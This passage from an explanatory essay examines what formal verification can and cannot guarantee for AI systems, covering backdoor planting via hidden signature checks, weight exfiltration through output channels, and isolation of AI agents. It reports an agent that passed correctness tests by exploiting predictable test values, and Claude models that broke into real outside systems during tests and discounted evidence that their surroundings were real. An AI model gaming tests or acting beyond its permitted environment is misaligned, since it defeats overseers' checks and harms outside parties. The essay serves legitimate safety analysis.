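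The proposal allows world models ranging from simulators that nobody can inspect to models proved to be faithful simplifications of physics, and specifications ranging from hand-written rules about narrow matters to a complete account of everything humans want. The paper's nearer-term examples are modest, and include AI chips that stop working outside a permitted region and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The paper concedes that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" is hard to formalise, because harm is vague and depends on countless facts about the world. It also warns that substitutes that are easier to formalise tend to fail once a capable system optimises against them.

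### Critics and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with formally checked software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounted for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. Dickson adds that the threats people fear most are the hardest to model. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, but proving that new DNA is harmless would require something like a simulated human body.

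Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, thinks that verifying a system against a world model moves the problem without solving it, because its proponents then have to convince him that the model matches the world. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and why. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) shows formally that a system with a wrong world model can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. However, the paper defines safety in terms of the system's real environment, which nobody has in mathematical form either.

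Not everyone who considers advanced AI an extreme danger wants such proofs. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, answers "No" and expresses doubt that a proof of good behaviour is possible even in principle.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that a regulator can dispute them. Hatfield-Dodds's list of things that could go wrong would contain such beliefs too. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker because it is about future systems, and because people cannot read a model stored in an AI's weights.

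They also reply that the guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000 and ten steps a second, this minimum falls to 37% after 17 minutes and below 3% after an hour. A 99% guarantee for an hour's flight requires an ε of about one in 3.6 million. By the counting rule for tests, about 300 hours of flying, or more than 10 million steps, without a wrong prediction would support that if the steps were independent. It is feasible to collect that much data for predictions about wind and brakes, but nobody can collect that many checked examples for predictions about who is inside a building.

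Other replies narrow the claim. One commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposal asks for synthesisers that cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of pathogens rather than a simulated body. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replied that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems to be verifiable. Another commenter accepted this for a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions, but asked how anyone would specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's database through a series of innocent requests. Omohundro then said he aimed to protect infrastructure, meaning software, cryptography and hardware.

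Human behaviour is similarly difficult to model. The proposal would let the world model contain a set of possible human behaviours and have the verifier check all of them. This can work for a pedestrian, since "moves in any direction at up to 3 metres per second" is a crude but safe assumption. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what equivalent assumption about human psychology would make it possible to prove that an AI could not manipulate its users. A set broad enough to contain every possible reaction would probably be too broad for the verifier to prove anything.

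*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, from a model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. In one of its examples, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores data. The agent made the program six times faster and passed every correctness test, because the test values were predictable and the new program recomputed them instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the program must store what users give it, and real users' values are not predictable. A proof can show whether a program meets its written requirements in the assumed environment, but in an open and changing world it generally cannot show that either gap is closed. The paper recommends narrowing both gaps with evidence from deployment.

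### ARIA's programme changes course

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has been testing the proposal since mid-2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a specification.

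In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have trained specialised AI models for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities. The £18 million went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him, wrote in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

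The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round for physical systems, but first-round projects, such as one on medicine supply chains, continue to their scheduled end. The whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

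ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to its critics. Still, the funding has moved from outcomes in the physical world towards code, where specifications are easiest to write and where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds expected formal verification to be useful. Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems, but he saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification. In the same debate, Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it now does. This makes proofs easier to produce but doesn't make specifications easier to write. Ammann acknowledges in the thesis that as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to check.

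### Can a proof exclude a hidden trigger?

A backdoor planted by the supplier is especially hard to rule out by proof, because the buyer cannot describe the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

Their first result uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The supplier adds a hidden signature check to an honest model. If an input carries a valid signature, the model returns whatever the supplier wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Nobody can produce a valid signature in any realistic time without the key, so no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the altered model differs from the honest one. This works for any model,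 although someone who inspects the model's internals might notice the check.

The second result shows that, for certain training methods, a supplier can use the prescribed algorithm and data, tamper only with the random numbers, and produce a model whose backdoor is undetectable even to a buyer with the weights and all the training data. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, and Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under those assumptions.

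This is consistent with the verifier being sound, because a proof covers every input in its set, including those that only the supplier can find. Suppose a valid signature can be hidden in an image by changes of two brightness levels. The network is then not locally robust, and no sound verifier will report that it is. But finding the counterexample would amount to forging a signature, so the verifier will run until its time limit and return "unknown". Networks without a backdoor often give the same result, as the 77 open instances for small vision transformers showed. An "unknown" is therefore no evidence of a backdoor, but a finished proof does exclude every trigger in the set. A buyer could insist on finished proofs, but would then reject many networks that have no backdoor.

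Which triggers a proof rules out depends on the set of inputs it covers. For the aircraft networks with five inputs, the proof about head-on encounters rules out any trigger in that whole region that would produce "clear of conflict". It does not rule out one that makes the aircraft turn left instead of right, because the property allows both. The proofs for the drone cover only faint changes to an image, so they do not cover a marking painted on a vehicle or a printed jacket. A verifier could let every pixel in a small square of a photograph take any value, which would cover all stickers at that spot, but only in that photograph. For a language model whose trigger is a phrase, the set would have to contain every prompt in which the phrase could occur.

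### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation. Erfan (2026) relays the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. The headline mentions only one of the causes the officials gave. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) adds ignored warnings to the causes. The AI system was Maven, made by Palantir, which says there is no evidence that its software was at fault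 (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

A proof that an image recogniser was robust would not have addressed any of these causes. If the imagery was out of date, the recogniser could have labelled it perfectly and still been wrong about what stood there in February.

Proofs about the surrounding software might have helped more. Engineers could have specified that no target goes forward if its latest image is more than, say, 30 days old. This is a property of ordinary code and fairly easy to prove. The rule would have stopped a target with old imagery, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand and the recorded date was when the image was taken, not when the file was last edited. A rule against strikes near listed schools would have worked only if the school was on the list.

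A proof can show that software blocks a target until a named officer has answered every warning attached to it. This helps only if the warnings reach the system and the officer does more than click "resolved". Public accounts leave unclear whether the warnings reached the system.

A proof cannot prevent people from relying too much on AI, because it covers only the software. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. A proof also cannot replace the analysts whose posts the Pentagon has cut.

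Palantir may well be right about its software. A program can meet its specification at every step even if it takes a target from an outdated file, ranks it correctly and passes it to an officer who approves it.

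## Does the proof hold for the system that is fielded?

Suppose the specification is right and a verifier has proved that the drone's recogniser meets it. The proof is about a file, usually in ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks that lists their layers and weights. Before the network runs on the drone, engineers may round the weights to fit a small chip, and a compiler then turns the network into instructions for a processor that computes with limited precision. Any of these steps can change the function that the drone computes, and then the proof may no longer apply. A cryptographic fingerprint of the file can show that the engineers started from the verified network, but not that the drone computes the same outputs.

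### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, whereas every device rounds. Suppose the benefits office's software computes a claim's score as 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 and sends the claim to a caseworker if the score is above 100. The exact score is 100.8, so a verifier would prove that the claim goes to a caseworker. On a device that keeps only three significant digits, the result depends on the order of addition:

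- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: The sum in brackets is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again gives 100 again, so the claim does not go to a caseworker.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): The sum in brackets is 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101, so the claim goes to a caseworker.

Real devices keep more digits but behave the same way. In the 32-bit format that most machine-learning libraries use by default, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 equals 16,777,216 if the device adds from left to right, and 16,777,218 if it adds the ones first. The order changes a decision only when the score is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 90, the claim above would go to a caseworker either way.

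Rounding can also break a property that holds everywhere in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks apply to each neuron's sum. Its exact value always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it is 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. The divisor should be 16.00000286, but the format cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381, which makes the result too small. A fraud score built on this function could be monotonic in exact arithmetic and still drop slightly on the office's server when an applicant's deposits rise.

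A drop of 0.00000006 will rarely matter to a benefits office, but an attacker can search for cases where such errors matter. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs to a trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's claims about its robustness. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives the wrong answer. The constructed networks should worry a military buyer more, because a dishonest supplier could use one to obtain a certificate for a property that the network lacks.

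A verifier can allow for rounding by proving slightly more than the specification requires. When a device adds up n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever order it adds them in. For 1,000 products with absolute values that add up to 50, this is about 0.003. If "bus" provably beats every other label by more than the possible error in the scores, the device will also choose "bus". The margin has to be larger for a deep network, because errors from early layers pass through all the later ones. Few developers of competition tools say that their tools account for rounding. PyRAT's developers do, but according to Ladner and colleagues their claim covers only calculations on ordinary processors, and PyRAT also uses graphics processors for large networks.

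### Verifying the code that runs the network

Another remedy is to verify the program that runs the network, including its exact sequence of operations and roundings. General-purpose software verifiers can do this in principle. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. About half the programs had the property being checked.

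The team established the right answers in advance. For single functions, it tried every possible 32-bit input. Of 115 textbook properties of these functions, such as "the result never falls as x rises", 29 failed in 32-bit arithmetic.

Each of the eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many lack full support for the standard mathematical functions, but supplying code for these barely helped. The team works on one of the verifiers, ESBMC, so it had no obvious reason to understate their performance. It also found that most of the verifiers had improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after it released an earlier version of the test set.

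For now, an engineer has to choose between tools that handle millions of neurons but ignore rounding and tools that model rounding exactly but handle little more than one layer.

One result suggests that the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic is often small in practice. The team translated two sets of problems from the neural network competition into C and ran the known counterexamples again. The counterexamples stopped working for only 2 of the 208 properties that the competition's tools had disproved. This result does not extend to the properties that the tools had proved, which are the ones a buyer relies on, because the team had to take those proofs on trust.

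### Fewer bits and different processors

Quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits to fit them on a small chip, changes the network much more than ordinary rounding does. The earlier two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), was proved to satisfy y ≤ 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. With three bits, a chip can store the seven multiples of 1/3 from −1 to 1. The weights of 1 stay the same, but 0.5 lies halfway between 1/3 and 2/3. If it becomes 2/3, the network returns 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, for x = 1, and the property fails. With eight bits, the steps shrink to 1/127 and 0.5 becomes 64/127. The output then never exceeds 64/127, or about 0.504, so the property still holds.

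The obvious course is to verify the quantised network, since that is what the drone will run. The verifier must then also model the chip's rounding between layers. Proving the property for a range of weights, as NNV3 can, avoids a separate proof for each chip but gives looser bounds.

The traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition take quantisation to its limit. Ladner and colleagues describe them as binarised: nearly all their parameters are either +1 or −1 and need one bit each. The largest would fit into about 0.23 megabytes, compared with 7.1 at 32 bits per parameter. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of these networks, and only three of the 13 tools disproved any. One likely reason is that the neurons pass on only the sign of a sum, so a tiny change near zero can turn −1 into +1. But the benchmark contains no ordinary versions of the same networks, so it cannot show how much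 of the failure is due to binarisation.

Two processors can produce different outputs from the same weights. The ONNX format does not fix the order of additions, and Manino and colleagues note that one file can give inconsistent results on different hardware and software. Convolution, an operation that image networks rely on, can be computed by several algorithms that give the same result in exact arithmetic but round differently. A compiler may reorder additions for speed, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Chips built for AI also use shorter number formats, such as Google's 16-bit BFloat16, in which 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

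Engineers can keep the order of operations fixed by converting the network to plain C, as the team did with tools made for microcontrollers. A verified compiler would then preserve that order in the machine code. This suits a small network on a simple chip, but a large recogniser would probably lose most of the speed it gets from a graphics processor.

### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also leads to disputes about counterexamples, which ought to be easy to check. In earlier years, the competition accepted a counterexample even if it missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to a slightly relaxed version of it.

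In 2026 the organisers tightened the rule so that a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. They run the network on that input with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor, and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise the other tools.

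The two-neuron network's output never exceeds 0.5, so the property y ≤ 0.50005 holds. A tool that wrongly submits x = 0.7 as a counterexample still receives ten points, because the output there is 0.5, only 0.00005 short of breaking the property. A tool that proves the property also receives ten points. The organisers call the rule a compromise, because their reference calculation also rounds and may misjudge an input whose output is very close to the limit. The new rule does at least prevent a tolerance from discrediting a correct proof.

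### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs of their own. In the regular track, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Correct answers | Penalised answers | Where the penalties fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 in safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
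| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | safeNLP (54), malware (2), ACAS Xu (1), control certificates (1) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | Logic puzzles (14) |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Distorted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Generated road pictures (2) |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | Logic puzzles (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These totals combine false proofs, which can put a dangerous network into service, with faulty counterexamples, which mostly waste an engineer's time. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug, which he has since fixed, spoiled the tool's counterexamples, so most of its 955 penalties are probably not false proofs.

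About 3.4% of NeuralSAT's answers and 4% of nnenum's drew a penalty, and the tools' developers give no explanation in the competition report. If even a modest share of those answers were false proofs, that would be far too many for a safety case. Kaulen and colleagues list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for 2025, when NeuralSAT came second. The tool may have had these bugs all along, or the stricter rule may have rejected counterexamples that would have passed before.

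A clean record is also weak evidence, because the organisers can expose a false proof only if they have a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited it with 204 proved properties because no tool had found a counterexample to them.

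Two benchmarks are designed to catch false proofs. SoundnessBench has 60 problems, some with planted counterexamples that the standard attacks tend to miss. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed it, and their own tool received its only penalty on it. The other benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles into networks. Half of the puzzles have a solution and half do not, so the right verdict for each network is known in advance.

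As described earlier, networks of this kind also have to exclude any input x between 0 and 1. The ones that Manino and colleagues built do so by calculating

x − ReLU(2x − 1).

This equals x for x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above 0.5, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. The specification requires it to be zero, which rules out all other inputs.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but a buyer who receives the verdict "proved" has to trust the whole verifier, including its GPU code and its solver. The remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much smaller program can check it.

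Such a proof of y ≤ 0.6 for the two-neuron network could consist of the two cases from the branch-and-bound example, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, and the inequalities that limit y to 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every x, that each inequality follows from the definition of ReLU, and that the arithmetic is right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the inequalities. In a larger network, the proof lists a multiplier for each inequality. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that the total contradicts the claim that the property fails. Such multipliers always exist for linear inequalities with no common solution. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier can no longer produce a false proof. The checker may also be small enough for engineers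 to verify with a proof assistant.

Such a proof for one of the aircraft networks would take up roughly 9 megabytes, which is easily manageable. Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network for the head-on property, which leaves about the same number of cases. Each case has three inequalities for each of the 300 neurons, so the proof would contain about 1.1 million multipliers, at eight bytes each. VGG-16 has millions of neurons, so a single case could need more multipliers than that entire proof.

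The verifier also has to save the multipliers as it works, and arithmetic with exact fractions is slow. Fast verifiers calculate with rounded numbers on graphics processors, so some of their multipliers may narrowly fail the exact check and need repair. The developers of these verifiers would also have to justify every shortcut in a form that the checker accepts.

Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. They cite three works on producing such proofs, including one whose authors include both developers of NeuralSAT. A buyer could already require proofs by contract, at least for small networks. Even a checked proof would apply only to exact arithmetic unless its inequalities allowed for the device's rounding.

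### After the network changes

A proof covers one set of weights. Retraining changes them, and so does fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on a smaller set of new examples. The result is a new function, and the old proof does not guarantee its behavior until someone shows that the proof still applies. If fine-tuning changes the constant in the two-neuron network from 0.5 to 0.7, the output reaches 0.7 at x = 1 and the property y ≤ 0.6 fails.

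Sometimes the old proof has enough slack to cover the change. The output of the original network never exceeds 0.5, which leaves 0.1 to spare. Suppose an update moves each of the network's five numbers (two input weights, one constant and two output weights) by at most 0.02. The first neuron's output then changes by at most 0.02, and the second's by at most 0.04, because both its weight and its constant may have moved. The changed output weights add at most 0.02 × 1.02 and 0.02 × 0.54. In total, y can rise by at most

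0.02 + 0.04 + 0.0204 + 0.0108 = 0.0912,

so it stays below 0.6 and nobody needs to run the verifier again. This kind of argument quickly becomes useless for deep networks. If each layer can double a change, 16 layers can multiply it by about 65,000, and even a tiny update uses up the slack.

The engineer can also prove the property in advance for a range of weights, as NNV3 did in the test with handwritten digits. But that test covered only small changes to the weights of a single layer, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the weights of many layers, often by more.

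A more flexible method keeps the old proof's list of cases and recalculates the bounds with the new weights. If the constant changes from 0.5 to 0.55, the same two cases still work, because the output is zero for x ≤ 0 and at most x − (x − 0.55) = 0.55 otherwise. If the constant changes to 0.7, the bound for the case x ≥ 0 rises to 0.7, and the verifier has to continue from there until it finds the counterexample. Reusing the cases saves the search for good splits, but the verifier still has to check every case again.

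Facts that the verifier derived about the old network must also be rechecked. In the original network, the first neuron can never be off while the second is on. If an update changes the second neuron's sum from x − 0.5 to x + 0.1, this combination occurs for every x between −0.1 and 0, and a verifier that still skipped it could miss a counterexample. The method of Elsaleh and colleagues saves such facts between queries, but it was designed for repeated queries about the same network.

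Reusing proofs matters little for small networks, because engineers can rerun the verifier after every update. A laptop can check even the aircraft networks within minutes. Reuse would help most with large image networks, where a single property can take many minutes to check and some checks never finish. But the depth of these networks also leaves the least slack, so engineers will usually have to verify them again from scratch after a substantial retraining.

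## What can be proved about the software and hardware around the model?

Retraining a recogniser can invalidate every proof about its weights, but the program that runs it usually stays the same. A proof that this program never writes outside its own memory still holds after retraining, because it covers any weights that fit the same layout. Much of a fielded AI system is ordinary code like this, which engineers know how to verify.

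### Why ordinary code is easier

Suppose the drone receives commands by radio. Each message states the length of the command, n, and then gives the command itself. The software copies the command into a buffer, a stretch of memory with 64 places numbered 0 to 63:

```
if (n > 64) return;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    buffer[i] = message[i];
```

Following the counter i is enough to prove that the program never writes outside the buffer. The counter starts at 0 and only rises, so it is never negative. The program stops before copying if n is greater than 64, and the copying line runs only while i is below n. So i is between 0 and 63 at every write, whatever the message contains.

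A proof that the program never reads outside the message would fail, because the counter stays below n but no line of code compares n with the number of bytes that arrived. An attacker can send 3 bytes and claim to have sent 64, and the program will then copy the next 61 bytes in memory as well. Heartbleed, a 2014 fault in software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, was caused by the same kind of missing check, and it let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. If the program also rejects messages in which n exceeds the number of bytes received, the second proof works too.

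The proofs are short because a programmer wrote the check for a reason, and the proof only has to state that reason explicitly. "Outside the buffer" also has an exact meaning, unlike "ambulance". Once engineers have verified this function, they can verify the code that calls it without re-examining the function. They can't verify a recogniser in parts this way, because nobody can say what its first half should produce.

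Real programs are much harder to verify than a three-line one. They share memory, wait for one another and run on machines with quirks. For decades, only a few small programs had complete proofs.

### The quadcopter and the Little Bird

DARPA tried such proofs on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2016. Albon (2025), in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, describes the programme's two closing demonstrations, one with a small quadcopter and the other, in 2017, with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

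Mills and colleagues recount that, at the start of the programme, a red team broke into the Little Bird's flight-control computer and took over the entire system. Engineers then rebuilt the software. They ran the mission computer's programs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that had already been formally verified. They used formal methods on the communications software so that the aircraft would reject forged or malformed commands. They also analysed a mathematical model of how the parts were connected, to show that data could flow only along the intended channels. None of these proofs covered a learned component.

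The same red team then had unrestricted access to the Little Bird for six weeks (or "months", according to another passage in the same article) and could not break in. DARPA next let the attackers start inside a partition, a walled-off part of the software that the helicopter did not need for flying. They could not get out of it or disrupt anything else. The safety pilots on board did not notice the intrusion, because the helicopter kept working normally. Hackers at the DEF CON conference later attacked the quadcopter and also failed.

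Mills and colleagues write that HACMS "proved unequivocally" that such aircraft can be protected. The red team's failure alone would be weak evidence, since the team may have missed something. It is more convincing when combined with the proofs, because the proofs exclude whole classes of attack under stated assumptions, and a red team with weeks to work will attack those assumptions.

The partition test matters most for AI. A drone's recogniser could run in the same kind of partition. If the partition holds, the recogniser can't alter the flight software or read its keys, whatever is wrong with it, including a planted backdoor. Engineers can know this without proving anything about the neural network. But the recogniser must have some channel for sending its labels, and if it labels an ambulance "military vehicle", the kernel will deliver that label intact. The software that receives the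 labels, or a monitor of what the aircraft does, has to protect against wrong ones.

### What seL4 guarantees and assumes

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. It controls which memory each program may use and which programs may exchange messages. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does little else, and drivers and network software run outside it with restricted rights. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code behaves exactly as specified for every input.

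The specification describes the kernel as an abstract machine with a set of permitted steps. The proof shows that every step of the C code corresponds to a permitted step with the same visible result. No permitted step crashes or writes outside the kernel's memory, so the code can't do either.

Programs on seL4 get access through capabilities, which are tokens that only the kernel can issue. The recogniser's partition might hold capabilities for its own memory, for reading camera images and for sending on one channel. It would then have no capability to write to the flight software's memory, so the kernel would refuse any attempt. Further proofs show that a program cannot change or read data without the right capabilities.

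These guarantees rest on assumptions about everything beneath the C code. The original proof assumed a correct compiler, and later work removed that assumption for some processors by comparing the compiled code with the C. The proof still assumes that the start-up code prepares the machine properly and that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, but some hardware doesn't. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the row beside it, which is impossible in the kernel's model of the machine. Devices that write directly to memory, such as many network cards, need separate hardware to restrict their access. The proofs about reading data also leave out timing, so one program may learn something about another from how long its own work takes.

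Whoever configures the system can undo the protection even if the software has no bugs. If they give the recogniser a capability for the flight software's memory, perhaps to save a copying step, seL4 will correctly let the recogniser write there.

### DARPA's 80 to 90%

Mills and colleagues show no calculation behind DARPA's estimate that formal methods could remove 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. The estimate is an informed guess by the agency that funded the tools, and it covers vulnerabilities, not successful attacks. A system with 50 vulnerabilities would still have 5 to 10, and an intruder may need only one. How far the intruder could then get depends on the barriers between the system's parts, which the partition test examined.

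The estimate does not apply to the learned parts of a system. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) sorts the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes and finds that most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws. Many arise from the training data or from the way models learn, so there is no faulty line of code to correct.

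DARPA's later programmes show the same division. SafeDocs deals with parsers, the programs that turn incoming data into a usable form, where faults like the one in the radio example are common. Assured Micropatching repairs old software whose source code is lost. When the Army tested its tools on the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, a red team broke in but could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. PROVERS aims to make proof tools usable by ordinary engineers. SABER, DARPA's programme for battlefield AI, relies on attack techniques and red teams. Albon reports that some of the agency's tools have entered military programmes but that adoption has been limited.

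### Many users on one processor

In a data centre, inference software passes prompts to a model and returns the answers. It processes many users' prompts together to keep costly graphics processors busy. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns that a failure to isolate users from one another on a shared processor could be very serious, now that governments and businesses depend on these services. The paper introduces Keystone, a project with Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build inference software with machine-checked guarantees. ARIA funds Keystone through the cybersecurity call of its Safeguarded AI programme.

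Isolation has a neat mathematical form. Let b be what user B sends, and let a and a′ be any two things that user A might send. If the software uses the same random numbers each time, the property is

out_B(a, b) = out_B(a′, b) for all a, a′ and b,

where out_B is the answer that B receives. If the equation holds, B can't learn anything about A's prompt from that answer. As with monotonicity, nobody has to define the right answer.

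Real inference software can break this equation without leaking any text. The number of prompts in a batch may change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which word the model picks. Engineers can keep the order constant or prove a weaker property, that the software never copies A's data into memory it uses for B. This weaker property rules out direct leaks, but B may still notice that answers come more slowly when A sends long prompts.

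A benefits office that sends claims to a commercial model would also want to know that the provider keeps no copies. Many providers promise "zero data retention", but Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that this is only a policy, and customers have no evidence that the software enforces it. Kang cites a November 2026 investigation by the security company Dragos, which found privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests marked for no retention.

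A provider that proves its software keeps no data must still convince customers that it runs that software. Confidential computing can help. The processor encrypts a program's memory and signs a fingerprint of the program with a key stored in the chip. Before sending any data, the customer checks that the fingerprint matches that of the verified program. The customer must still trust the chip and its maker, but relies much less on the provider's staff. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels for protecting model weights. According to the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two levels, which are designed to withstand attackers as capable as nation-states.

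### A data centre with one-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that would only run trained models and would operate at the highest of these levels. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with one-way links and uses formally verified protocols to transfer data between them. RAND wants few features, each built for its purpose, which also makes verification easier because there is less code to prove correct.

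A one-way link, or data diode, can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The hardware prevents data from flowing backwards, whatever the software does. One diode can carry prompts into the centre, but the answers must leave through another, and an attacker inside could try to send out the weights disguised as answers.

If 1,000 users each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the outgoing link must carry about 200 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a thief using the whole link would need about 58 days to copy a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. This delay is useful only if the link can't go faster and somebody notices that the answers have turned into nonsense. Engineers could prove that the software at the exit never exceeds the limit and releases data only in reply to a logged prompt, but they could hardly prove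 that no answer hides a few bits of the weights in its choice of words.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software is awkward for an army that wants new commercial models every month, because a model with a new design may need new inference code, and therefore new proofs. RAND also says such centres can be built now with proven technology, but this claim is untested because detailed design and prototyping are still to come.

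### The test environment that was online

Isolation also has to protect outside systems from the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. One reason it gives for this work is that AI agents might attack weaknesses in the systems around them.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

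The testers believed that no data sent from the model's machine could reach an address outside the test network, and a verifier could have checked this. Trying a few websites from that machine is poor evidence, because the addresses, port numbers and protocol in an ordinary packet take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Data may also get out through other machines.

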